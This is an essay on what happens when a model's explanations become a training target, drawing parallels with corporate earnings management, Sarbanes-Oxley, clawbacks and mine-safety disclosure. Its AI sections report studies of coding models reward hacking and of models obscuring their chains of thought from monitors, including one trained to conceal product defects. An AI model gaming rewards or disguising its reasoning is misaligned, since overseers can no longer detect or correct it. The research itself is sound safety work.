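# What happens to model behaviour when its own explanations become a training target

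## What it means to train a model on its explanations

Training a model on its explanations means rewarding or penalizing the reasons that accompany its outputs, as well as the outputs. A developer might penalize an image classifier when a heat map of its decision highlights the wrong part of the image, or reward a language model for written reasoning that a reviewer likes. Accountants have for decades studied a similar arrangement, in which someone scores a company's reports. The company may change what it does or only what it reports, and an outsider who sees only the report cannot easily tell which.

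A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability for each possible label. A training loss is a formula that measures how bad the model's outputs are for a given setting of the parameters. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, calculates which small changes to the parameters would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

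A loss that penalises only wrong answers does not constrain the model's reasons for its answers. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) retells the case of a system that learned from hospital records the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The records showed this pattern because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. Using the rule to decide whom to treat first would have endangered those patients.

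Ross's remedy is explanation regularization: adding a term to the training loss that penalizes a model when its explanations differ from those wanted. In outline,

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda L_{\text{reasons}} + \beta \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{answers}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{reasons}}$ measures how far the explanation is from the wanted one, and the last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ small. In Ross's own version $L_{\text{reasons}}$ grows with the model's sensitivity to input features that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the training will give up on answers to get better explanations.

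An explanation is any account of why a model gave an output. Three kinds matter here: attributions, concept scores and chains of thought. An attribution is a score for how much one input feature contributed to the output. Attributions for every pixel of an image make an attribution map, usually drawn as a heat map. Concept scores are a network's estimates of things a person can name, such as "curved beak", from which the network then calculates the label. These scores can also carry information about the answer beyond what the named concept contains, which researchers call leakage. A concept attribution is a score for how much one of these concepts contributed to the output. A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer.

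A separate procedure calculates the attribution map from a decision the model has already made. Concept scores and chains of thought come between the input and the output, so the output can depend on them, though it may depend on them only a little.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two easily confused qualities of an explanation: plausibility, or how right it looks to a person, and faithfulness, or how accurately it describes the computation that determines the model's output. Researchers can find out what determines the output by changing parts of the input or the model and observing the result.

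*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) cites systems that diagnosed pneumonia in chest X-rays from the tags hospitals leave on the images. If a developer attached a text generator to such a system and trained the generator on radiologists' reports, it would produce sentences about a cloudy patch in the left lung. A doctor would find them convincing, even though the diagnosis came from the tag. A heat map with one bright spot on the tag would be correct, but the same doctor would find it absurd.

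An explanation's plausibility is of little use unless the explanation is also faithful. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) examined four million predictions by models that answer questions about images. When the explanation was faithful, the models were correct about 90% of the time if it was highly plausible and about 12.5% of the time if it was highly implausible. When the explanation was unfaithful, its plausibility had essentially no relation to whether the answer was correct.

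Monitorability is a weaker standard than faithfulness for chains of thought. It is how well a reader of the reasoning can predict or detect what the model does. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes the two. Reasoning can omit some of what drove an answer and still contain enough for a reader to spot a problem.

### Three results of scoring an explanation

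Ross's method depends on a model's explanations describing its behaviour faithfully, so that constraining the explanations should also change the behaviour. If the explanations are unfaithful, three things can happen.

A reporting effect is a change in what a model reports without a matching change in the conduct or computation it reports on. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, deliberately produced one by retraining three image classifiers with a loss that pushed their heat maps away from the object, for instance onto the frame of the picture. The maps moved, but accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell by only one or two percentage points. Accuracy is a coarse check on how a network reaches its answers, but a network that had begun to classify photographs by their frames could hardly have stayed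 that accurate.

Companies can produce a reporting effect by buying renewable energy certificates. Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops* summarizes a study of 115 companies that reported a 31% cut in emissions from the energy they bought. The real cut was probably nearer 10%, and most of the rest came from certificates. In an article for the Royal Society of Canada, the researchers describe how a company on a dirty electricity grid can buy cheap certificates from an old Norwegian hydroelectric plant and report lower emissions without anyone building new renewable generation.

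A real effect is a change in behaviour or computation that the reporting requirement causes, and the change may be intended. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) trained a network on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner, whose shade indicated the digit. On test images with random shades, the network scored 78.9%. When training penalised attributions to the square, it scored 98.8%, the same as a network trained on digits without squares.

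The corporate counterpart is a 2013 British rule that required listed firms to report their greenhouse gas emissions but not to cut them. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that emissions at the affected firms fell by about 8% relative to a control group of other European firms. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated a fall of about 16% and attributed it to costly changes in operations.

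Training on explanations can also have unintended effects. Friedrich and colleagues repeated their experiment with pictures of clothing and, in one version, penalized a coarser type of heat map. Test accuracy rose from 58.3% to 78.6%, but a network trained without the squares reached 89.1%. Accuracy on the training images, where the square still indicated the correct class, fell from 99.5% to 90.2%. Most likely, the penalty also suppressed some of what the network needed to recognize the clothes.

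In *A Real Effects Perspective to Accounting Measurement and Disclosure*, Kanodia and Sapra (2016) reject the view that accounting is a "neutral onlooker". They warn that reporting rules can lead companies to invest short-sightedly or neglect sensible risk management. Real earnings management, which means changing business decisions to steer reported profit towards a target, is a related effect. How often this happens is contested. During the financial crisis of 2008–2009, many practitioners argued that making banks value their assets at market prices had deepened the slump, while defenders of the rule replied that the prices only reflected bad news.

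### A model with two costs

A simple mathematical model helps explain why training produces one result rather than another. Suppose a reported score has to rise by $T$. Real change $a$ and cosmetic change $b$ each raise it by one point per unit, so $a + b = T$. Real change takes effort $(c_a/2)a^2$ and cosmetic change takes effort $(c_b/2)b^2$, so each further unit of either takes more effort than the one before.

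At the cheapest mix, one more unit of real change must cost the same as one more unit of cosmetic change, since otherwise a small shift from one to the other would save something. Those marginal costs are $c_a a$ and $c_b b$. Setting them equal gives

$$a = T\,\frac{c_b}{c_a + c_b}, \qquad b = T\,\frac{c_a}{c_a + c_b}.$$

If $T = 10$, $c_a = 4$ and $c_b = 1$, then $a = 2$ and $b = 8$, so four fifths of the improvement is cosmetic. If an auditor makes cosmetic change harder, raising $c_b$ to 6, then $a = 6$ and $b = 4$. The score is still 10, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

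The conclusion depends on the target being fixed. Suppose instead that there is no target and each unit of score earns a reward $w$. Real and cosmetic change then each continue until their marginal cost equals the reward, at $a = w/c_a$ and $b = w/c_b$. The formula for $a$ does not include the cost of cosmetic change, so with $w = 8$, a better auditor makes the report more honest but leaves the conduct unchanged.

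| Arrangement | $c_b$ | Real change $a$ | Cosmetic change $b$ | Reported rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, $T = 10$ | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Fixed target, $T = 10$ | 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Reward, $w = 8$ | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Reward, $w = 8$ | 6 | 2 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

A fixed target acts like a price that rises whenever cheating gets harder. In the example, the company has to pay the marginal cost of the last unit, which rises from 8 to 24.

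Many explanation penalties in machine learning, including Ross's, are squared distances, which fall in between. A penalty of $(w/2)(T - a - b)^2$ leads to $a = T/(1 + c_a/w + c_a/c_b)$. With $w = 4$, raising $c_b$ from 1 to 6 increases real change, $a$, from about 1.7 to 3.75. A very large $w$ gives the same result as the fixed target, and with a very small $w$, $c_b$ hardly matters. Unintended real change can be added as a third route to the score, with its own coefficient like $c_a$ and $c_b$. Each route's share is inversely proportional to its coefficient, so a harmful shortcut with a small coefficient will take a large share.

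*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) points out that gradient-based attributions can change drastically when the input changes imperceptibly, even if the prediction stays the same. Explanations this unstable are easy to adjust, which makes $c_b$ low. The paper's method raises $c_b$ by penalizing unwanted attributions throughout a neighbourhood of each training example instead of only at the example itself. The method cut test errors by 20% compared with the best earlier methods.

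*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel for language models. It rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the output that follows. The paper distinguishes "revelation", where the strategy stays the same but the reasoning begins to expose it, from "replacement", where the strategy changes along with the reasoning. The training objective does not favour either. Which one occurs depends on what the model could already do and on how easily optimization can reach it.

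The experiment started with a coding model that had learned reward hacking, which means earning the training reward by a shortcut that does not do the task as intended. The model passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones, and its reasoning almost never showed that it was hacking. After the new training, hacking fell from 86.3% of attempts to 26.6% and correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, which is replacement. A monitor reading the reasoning caught 37.4% of the remaining hacks, up from 1.4% before the new training, which looks like revelation. Revelation is a welcome change, but it counts as a reporting effect under the definition above because the report can become more truthful without any change in behaviour.

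### Where the comparison with companies is loose

Kanodia and Sapra analyse only disclosure by people who already have the information. These managers learn nothing by reporting it to outsiders, and reporting changes their decisions only through how the outsiders might respond. Managers can also look ahead, weigh distant options, including ones the firm has never tried, and choose the cheapest overall.

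Gradient descent follows whichever small change lowers the loss most easily from the current parameters, regardless of who will read the explanation or what the reader will do. "Cost" in the two-cost model therefore means money, effort and the risk of being caught for a company, but for a network it means roughly how far the parameters must move and how much the other terms of the loss oppose that move. Training may stop at a mix of changes to the report and the conduct that has a lower cost than nearby mixes but not necessarily the lowest overall. Because the same parameters can produce both the report and the conduct, changing one may also change the other unintentionally.

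Language models come somewhat closer to a manager's foresight than image classifiers do. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on invented documents. Some taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Others described a monitor that reads its reasoning and threatened shutdown if the monitor found evidence of concealment. The model still denied defects in 55.6% of the cases where there was one, and its reasoning became harder to read. The description of the monitor was enough to produce this change, since the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning and training did not reward or penalize the chain of thought.

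### Four ways to tell the results apart

The most direct way to check an explanation is to change the supposed reason and see how the output responds. If a heat map marks one region as decisive, blanking out that region should make the model less confident, and keeping only that region should leave its confidence about the same. For written reasoning, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) lists the usual variants: plant a cue in the question and see whether the reasoning mentions it, edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or use the reasoning to predict answers to altered questions. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers tests like these alongside others that alter what the model itself knows.

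Anwar and colleagues swapped chains of thought between their coding model before training and the same model after training. The earlier model wrote correct code when given the later model's reasoning, so most of the improvement came from changes in the reasoning and little from changes in how the model turned reasoning into code.

Interventions are also problematic, since an image with part of it removed is unlike anything in the training data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out more generally that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and that the available proxies for faithfulness may disagree.

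The decoy digits show that a second explanation method can't replace an intervention. The penalty reduced the share of the decoy area highlighted by the attribution method used in training from 23.1% to zero. LIME, which was not used in training, still highlighted 32.1% of the area, down from 59.8%. Friedrich and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network still relied on the square. But the network did as well on random squares as one that had never seen any squares, so LIME's result may be misleading. One way to check explanation methods is to build models whose reasons are known in advance. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes two such models, one trained to use the right evidence in an image and the other to exploit a planted shortcut.

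An extra term in the loss can improve a model simply by constraining it, whatever the term contains. To test for this, Ying and colleagues trained one model with explanation targets marking the image regions that mattered and another with targets marking random regions. On test questions whose mix of types differed from the training set, accuracy was 43.8% with the proper targets, 33.3% with the random ones and 36.8% with no explanation targets. The gain therefore depended on the information in the targets, but the test cannot show that the model now bases its decisions on the regions it was trained towards.

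Another method is to test the model on data where the shortcut fails, as with the random grey squares. This gives the strongest evidence that a classifier has stopped using a given feature, and it needs no explanation method, but someone must know what the shortcut is and have data without it. Ying and colleagues looked for a replacement among scores meant to measure whether a model is right for the right reasons, and found none. Accuracy on familiar data correlated at 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted questions, and adding the "right reason" scores lowered the correlation to 0.852.

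Last, one can compare the model with one trained in the same way except that nobody scored its explanations. Downar and colleagues used a control group of European firms for the same purpose in studying the carbon rule. Anwar and colleagues added a run that rewarded only longer reasoning. At matched length, the monitor caught only 3.9% of hacks in that run, so length does not explain the gain in detection. But correct solutions rose in that run too, from 11.2% to 26.5%, which suggests that a fair part of the change in behaviour came from longer reasoning.

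However, training can change a model's reasoning even when the reward doesn't score it. Yan and Hewitt trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the reward matched the task, and neither reward scored the reasoning. When the reward favoured breaking a stated word limit, the models wrote up to three times the permitted length while discussing in their chains of thought how to stay within it. Across all the tasks, a monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that scoring only the outputs can affect the reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize the habit to its chain of thought. Also, because the output follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces both.

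## Sarbanes–Oxley and the management of reported profit

Managers who want to report a higher profit can change the accounts or change how they run the business. In July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies, the US Congress made changing the accounts riskier by passing the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The act required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial statements, and auditors to examine the internal controls behind them. Researchers have since tried to establish whether managers stopped influencing reported profit or changed how they did it.

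Profit differs from cash because accountants try to assign income and costs to the year they belong to, regardless of when the money moves. They call the differences accruals. A company that delivers goods in December and collects the money in February counts the sale in December. It must also estimate how many customers will never pay, how many products will come back under warranty and how fast its machines will wear out. Those estimates need judgement, and an optimistic one raises this year's profit without changing anything the company does. Raising profit this way is called accrual-based earnings management. The gain is usually temporary, because a customer's failure to pay eventually has to be recorded as a cost.

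In real earnings management, managers change the business itself. They can cut research, which companies generally have to deduct from profit in the year they spend the money. They can have a factory make more than the company sells, which spreads the fixed costs over more units, so the share assigned to unsold goods is not yet deducted from profit. Or they can offer discounts in December to bring forward sales that the company would otherwise have made in January.

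### Four ways to find 200,000 dollars

Suppose a manufacturer makes and sells 100,000 units a year at 100 dollars each. Materials and labour cost 38 dollars a unit. The factory costs 2.2 million dollars a year regardless of output, which works out at 22 dollars a unit. The company also spends 1.2 million on research and 1.6 million on sales and administration, and it expects customers to leave 400,000 dollars of bills unpaid. In millions of dollars, its profit is

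$$10.0 - 6.0 - 1.2 - 1.6 - 0.4 = 0.8.$$

Investors expect 1.0, so the managers are 200,000 dollars short.

They could lower the estimate of unpaid bills to 200,000 dollars without moving any cash. If the first estimate was right, the other 200,000 will count against next year's profit.

They could cancel a research project that costs 200,000 dollars. If the project would have brought in 300,000, in today's money, the company ends up 100,000 poorer.

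The company could make 110,000 units and still sell 100,000. Spreading the factory's cost over more units would reduce it from 22 dollars a unit to 20, so the cost of the units sold would fall from 6.0 million dollars to 5.8 million. But the company would also have spent 380,000 dollars on materials and labour for 10,000 units that nobody had ordered.

Or they could take 10,000 units already in stock, valued at 60 dollars each, and sell them in December for 80 dollars in cash to customers who would have paid 100 in January. That adds 200,000 dollars to this year's profit and takes 400,000 off next year's.

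| Thousands of dollars | Reported profit | Cash this year, against plan | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 800 | 0 | None |
| Lower the estimate of unpaid bills | 1,000 | 0 | 200 off next year's profit |
| Cancel research | 1,000 | +200 | 300 of income lost |
| Overproduce | 1,000 | −380 | 200 of factory costs still to count, plus storage |
| Discount | 1,000 | +800 | 400 off next year's profit |

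Lowering the estimate is a reporting effect, because it makes the accounts wrong without changing the business. Cancelling the research project harms the business, though the accounts remain correct. An auditor can challenge the estimate but has no obvious grounds for objecting to a research budget.

*Real earnings management* (Habib, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2022), a review of 154 papers, describes another difference, which Zang (2012) introduced to the field. Managers have to change the business during the year, but they can adjust the estimates after it ends, so they can use accruals to fill whatever gap the real measures have left.

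### Before and after 2002

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007) provide the best-known evidence on the Act in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*. They used 87,217 annual observations on 8,157 American non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005.

Nobody outside a company can see how much of its accruals is manipulation, so the study estimated what was normal and treated the rest as suspicious. For each industry and year it fitted the equation

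$$\frac{TA_{it}}{A_{i,t-1}} = k_1\frac{1}{A_{i,t-1}} + k_2\frac{\Delta R_{it}}{A_{i,t-1}} + k_3\frac{P_{it}}{A_{i,t-1}} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $TA$ is company $i$'s total accruals in year $t$ (profit minus operating cash flow), $A$ its assets, $\Delta R$ its growth in revenue and $P$ its property and equipment. The researchers then used the fitted $k$s to predict each company's normal accruals, first subtracting any growth in unpaid customer bills from $\Delta R$, since managers can inflate sales on credit. They called the gap between actual and predicted accruals "discretionary", and took its absolute size because inflated accruals reverse in later years.

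Their measures of real management work the same way, using similar equations to predict a company's production costs, discretionary spending (research, advertising, selling and administration) and operating cash flow, mostly from its sales. Production costs here include growth in inventory, so the overproducing manufacturer above would have production costs of $6.38 million, compared with $6.0 million for an honest company with the same sales.

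The table gives the average departures from the long-run trend, as percentages of a company's assets.

| Measure | Scandal years, 2000–2001 | After the Act, 2002–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of discretionary accruals | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Abnormal production costs | +0.8 (not significant) | +3.2 |
| Abnormal discretionary spending | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| Abnormal operating cash flow | −0.7 | +0.7 |

Discretionary accruals fell after the Act, mostly the kind that raises profit. Production costs rose and discretionary spending fell, as they would if managers had turned to overproduction and budget cuts. Cash flow is harder to interpret because, in the worked example, cancelling research raised it and overproducing lowered it.

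Cohen and colleagues also combine the three measures of real management into a single index, which makes the case look weaker than it is. The index was already 0.033 above trend in the scandal years and rose only to 0.041 afterwards. The 2007 manuscript defines the index as a plain sum, so a cut in discretionary spending lowers it, even though such a cut is a form of real management. The separate measures show a much clearer turn in 2002.

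A further test covered companies with an obvious motive to manage reported profit, such as those whose profit was between zero and half a percent of assets. Their discretionary accruals averaged 7.3% of assets before the Act and 5.2% after it, while their index of real management rose from −0.114 to 0.010. Companies that just matched the previous year's profit or just met analysts' forecasts showed the same pattern. However, in both periods these companies scored lower on real management than other companies, which is odd if the index measures what managers do to narrowly reach a target.

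The researchers do not attribute the fall in discretionary accruals after 2002 to the Act alone. The scandals had also made investors, auditors and regulators more vigilant, and the study has no comparison group of companies exempt from the new rules. The researchers also could not tell whether the total amount of earnings management had changed. Once they accounted for executives' stock options and shares, the rise in discretionary accruals during the scandal years disappeared, but the fall after 2002 remained.

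### What executives said, and what clawbacks did

Executives have been fairly open about managing reported profit. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a late-2003 survey of finance chiefs and other financial executives at 401 companies, 78% of whom said they would give up economic value for smooth profits. Habib and colleagues quote the same survey as finding that 80% would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet a profit target, and 55.3% would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value.

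The executives were more reluctant to use accounting adjustments, even legal ones, which the researchers suggest may be due to the stigma of fraud after Enron. Many thought sacrificing value to meet a target was the lesser evil, because missing it can send the share price down sharply. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, the same researchers concluded that companies chasing profit targets had destroyed more value than the recent high-profile frauds.

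Only about one in ten of the executives approached replied. The survey also came after the Act, so it can't show that their preferences had changed. Executives may also find it easier to admit to delaying a project than to manipulating the accounts. Still, the survey is direct evidence that managers make this trade-off consciously, which no statistical estimate of "normal" spending can provide.

Clawbacks offer a cleaner comparison than the Act because companies adopted them at different times. A clawback lets a board recover pay that executives earned because of misstated accounts. Among industrial companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, the number with clawbacks grew from 19 in 2005 to 444 in 2009. In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) paired 236 adopters with similar companies that had not adopted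 clawbacks and compared how the two groups changed.

Accrual-based earnings management fell at the adopters relative to their partners, and real earnings management rose. The total did not fall and may have risen slightly. Most of the switch happened at fast-growing companies and at those whose shareholders trade often, where managers have the most to lose from a disappointing result. Adopters that increased real earnings management had higher profitability and share returns for a while, but the advantage was gone after three years.

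Boards chose to adopt these provisions, so a company might have adopted them when its business was changing anyway. Matching companies on size, growth and similar traits reduces this problem but does not remove it. Real management is not always harmful. According to Habib and colleagues, some studies, including Gunny (2010), found that companies that used it went on to perform well, perhaps because confident managers were signalling good prospects.

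Earlier studies had found fewer misstatements after companies adopted clawbacks. Chan and colleagues cite Denis (2012), who warns that clawbacks give managers a new reason to avoid correcting the accounts, because a clawback can apply only after a company has corrected them publicly. The lower count may therefore mean that companies made fewer errors or that they admitted fewer of them.

### Why credible accounts can make things worse

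A manager who can no longer hit a target one way has an obvious reason to try another. Ewert and Wagenhofer (2005) identified a second reason, which applies even when there is no target.

They argue, in Chan and colleagues' summary, that tighter standards leave less room for manipulating accruals, so reported profit becomes a better guide to what a company is worth. Investors then raise the share price further for each extra dollar of profit, and boards may tie more of their managers' pay to profit. Managers therefore gain more from each extra dollar, including a dollar that comes from cancelling research.

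In the two-cost model, the reward per point was fixed, so better auditing did not affect real change. Ewert and Wagenhofer argue that tighter standards also raise the reward. With real manipulation $r$ and accrual manipulation $b$ as the two routes, the manager again chooses $r = w/c_r$ and $b = w/c_b$. Suppose $c_r$ stays at 4 and tighter standards raise $c_b$ from 1 to 6 as before, but also raise the reward $w$ from 8 to 10 by making profit more credible. Accrual manipulation then falls from 8 to about 1.7, and total manipulation falls by more than half, but real manipulation, which damages the business, rises from 2 to 2.5.

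The clawback evidence fits both explanations. Earlier research cited by Chan and colleagues found that share prices responded more strongly to reported profit once a company had adopted a clawback, as Ewert and Wagenhofer's argument requires. But the switch was concentrated where pressure to hit short-term targets was greatest, which looks more like managers replacing a method they could no longer use.

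### What it would cost to eliminate misreporting

In *Information versus Investment*, Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina (2022) estimated the economic cost of the switch, which the evidence above does not measure. They used a mathematical model of an economy in which managers choose how much to misreport and how much to invest in intangibles such as research and organization.

Managers in the model own shares, which gives them a reason to invest well. They also gain from reporting at least average profit and lose from reporting erratic profit. If they misreport, they face a fixed chance of being caught and a penalty of $\kappa_f + \kappa_q b^2$ if they are, where $b$ is the accumulated misstatement relative to the size of the economy. The researchers chose values for the model's unknowns that made simulated companies resemble real ones on 21 statistics, such as how often companies had to correct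 their accounts and how investment moved with profit. The estimated chance of detection was 1.3% a year.

They then made the penalty so severe that nobody in the model misreported. Managers instead used investment to manage reported profit, typically cutting it when chance events had lowered profit and raising it when profit was high. Average investment rose, but it now followed accounting noise that a manager interested only in the company's value would have ignored. Although the accounts contained no false entries, profit had become a poorer guide to a company's value. Investors therefore required a higher return, which raised companies' cost of capital by 0.3 percentage points, and the average company lost 5.7% of its value. The 2023 version of *Information versus Investment* gives the same figure.

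Social welfare hardly moved. It rose by 0.1%, because investment in new products also benefits other companies, and there was more of it.

This is an argument against extreme penalties, but moderate ones are beneficial. As the penalty rises from a low level, companies at first gain value because more honest accounts make it cheaper to raise money. The best level of $\kappa_q$ for society was about 2.6 times the researchers' estimate for the years after the Act, and the best level for the companies themselves was somewhat lower. Removing managers' short-term incentives while leaving the penalties unchanged increased company value by 2.4%.

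The 5.7% is only a rough estimate. An early version of *Information versus Investment* put the loss at 1%, so the figure evidently depends a good deal on the model's design. The calculation also holds pay contracts fixed, whereas a real board that saw its managers distorting investment might change how it paid them.

Terry and colleagues also estimated the penalties separately for the years before the Act. They found that the consequences were only slightly harsher afterwards and that detection was no more likely. If the Act barely changed the penalties for misreporting, it is less likely to have caused a large switch. In years when real companies overstated their profits, their intangible investment was about 2.5% lower than usual, which suggests that managers under pressure sometimes use both methods.

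### The dispute over measurement

The main objection to this research is that its measures of real management may reflect ordinary differences between businesses. Most studies, including the one by Cohen and colleagues, use three measures that Roychowdhury introduced in 2006. Habib and colleagues point out that these measures assume that companies in an industry would have the same pattern of costs without manipulation, and that sales alone drive those costs.

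Srivastava (2019) found that companies systematically violate both. If two shoe companies have equal sales, but one advertises an expensive brand and the other sells plain shoes cheaply, the equations predict the same spending for both, so the cheap seller appears to have cut its budget. Siriviriyakul (2021) found that the supposedly abnormal amounts are large and persist from year to year. Discounts and overproduction raise one year's profit at the expense of the next, so their effects should reverse. A company that looks abnormal every year probably just has an unusual business.

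In simulations, Cohen and a different set of co-authors (2020) found that the measures are only modestly wrong in broad samples but badly wrong among companies with extreme size, valuation or sales growth. The Sarbanes–Oxley study covers thousands of companies, so its results are more reliable than the clawback study's finding about fast-growing ones.

Yazdifar, Hesarzadeh and colleagues raise a further problem in *Methodological Issues in Real Earnings Management*, arguing that combined measures can mislead and discard information. This criticism is relevant to Cohen and colleagues' index and to the claim that total earnings management did not fall after clawbacks, since that total adds abnormal cash flow and abnormal spending to accruals.

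Some researchers have responded by building better measures. Srivastava's version takes account of a company's size, profitability, valuation, past behaviour and next year's sales. Another, from Vorst (2016), uses reversal to identify manipulation. Siriviriyakul found that this measure gives smaller amounts, which neither persist nor vary with a company's performance. Few researchers have adopted these measures, however, and Srivastava concedes that even the fuller equation can't separate manipulation from a sensible response to a shock. This is a problem for 2002, because the American economy had just been through a recession and a collapse in technology shares. Cohen and colleagues controlled for economic growth, but a single national figure can't show what happened to each company.

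Comparisons over time answer part of the objection. The cheap shoe company was cheap both before and after it adopted a clawback, so a fixed difference like this cancels out when researchers compare changes. The business would have to change at about the same time as the company adopted the clawback to produce a false result.

Other evidence depends less on the disputed equations. Raghunandan (2021), which Habib and colleagues describe, found that companies which just met their profit targets were more likely to underpay their workers illegally. Lamoreaux and colleagues (2021) studied companies whose auditors had newly come under inspection by the American audit regulator. The usual measures of real management rose, and the companies that cut research most later innovated markedly less. This does not prove a motive, because a company that cut research for honest reasons might also innovate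 less. But the drop in innovation was a real loss, and the cuts came when tougher inspection of auditors had made accruals harder to manipulate.

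## Mine-safety records in company filings

In 2010 the US Congress required mining companies to give their shareholders safety records that a government agency was already publishing. The requirement, Section 1503 of the Dodd–Frank Act, applies to companies that operate mines in the United States and file reports with the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule gave the records new readers but added almost no information, so researchers could study the effect of the audience alone.

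The records come from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), whose inspectors generally visit underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice. They issue a citation or an order when they find a violation. MSHA's website shows the inspections, violations and accidents at each mine. Under the rule set out in the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), companies must repeat part of this record in their quarterly and annual reports, including specified violations, proposed fines, legal actions and deaths. If inspectors find an imminent danger, the company must also file a Form 8-K, a notice of important news between regular reports. PolicyRisk's *Reporting requirements regarding coal or other mine safety*, a summary of the statute updated in April 2026, lists the requirement as current law.

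### Fewer citations and injuries

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners do not. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* puts the number of SEC-filing owners at 151. After the rule, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% at these owners' mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* adds that productivity fell by 0.9%.

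These changes look like a real effect. Government inspectors write the citations, so a company can't reduce them by describing itself more favourably, and counting them per inspection hour accounts for changes in how long inspectors spend at a mine. Injury counts are less reliable because mine operators report them to MSHA. But the only injuries companies must list in the filings are fatal ones, so the rule gave them little direct reason to hide others. Lower productivity is also consistent with miners taking more care, though this evidence is weaker, and an earlier draft by Christensen and colleagues called it only "suggestive".

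*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* reports a similar trade-off after mining disasters. In the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state were 18–80% lower and productivity was 11% lower. The lost output cost about two and a half times the estimated value of the added safety.

Those results also point to another possible cause of the improvement after 2010. In April of that year, three months before Dodd–Frank became law, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The explosion would also have affected mines outside the rule, so the comparison should remove most of its effect, unless companies with public shareholders reacted more strongly.

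Christensen and colleagues think the rule worked by making investors more aware of safety. When a company reported an imminent danger order on a Form 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on MSHA's website. The typical share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points more negative when the company had filed an 8-K. If investors had already been reading the website, publishing the same facts again should have had no effect on them.

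Olsen and colleagues (2020), however, found in *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* that share prices did not react to coal companies' regular safety disclosures, and usually did not react to an accident that killed one miner. The two findings are compatible if investors pay attention to an urgent notice about one dangerous mine but skip a table at the back of a quarterly report. In that case, the 8-K probably caused most of the response that the other study found.

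### Why a report changes the decision

Kanodia and Sapra's theory starts from the fact that managers care what outsiders think, for instance because the share price affects their pay. Managers work out how investors will interpret a report and choose their actions accordingly, and investors allow for this.

Suppose a mine's managers want a high share price today and must choose an amount of safety, $s$. Safety is cheaper in good rock, and only the managers know the quality of the rock, $t$. Each further unit of safety costs $s - t$ and adds $m$ to the mine's long-run value. Each unit of rock quality also adds $g$ to the mine's value in other ways. Long-term owners do best if the managers add safety until the last unit costs as much as it adds, which gives $s = t + m$.

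Investors see only a report equal to $s$ plus a random error. An unexpectedly high figure could mean good rock, which leads managers to choose more safety, or it could be an error. Investors therefore believe only a fraction of the surprise,

$$\beta = \frac{\text{variance of } t}{\text{variance of } t + \text{variance of the error}}.$$

An extra unit of safety raises the reported figure by one, and investors respond by raising the share price by $(m+g)\beta$. They pay for the safety itself and also for the good rock that it seems to indicate. Managers foresee this response and continue until the last unit costs that much:

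$$s = t + (m+g)\beta.$$

With $m = 6$, $g = 3$ and a variance of 4 for $t$, the result depends on the report's precision as follows.

| Variance of the error | $\beta$ | Safety beyond $t$ (best amount: 6) |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 |

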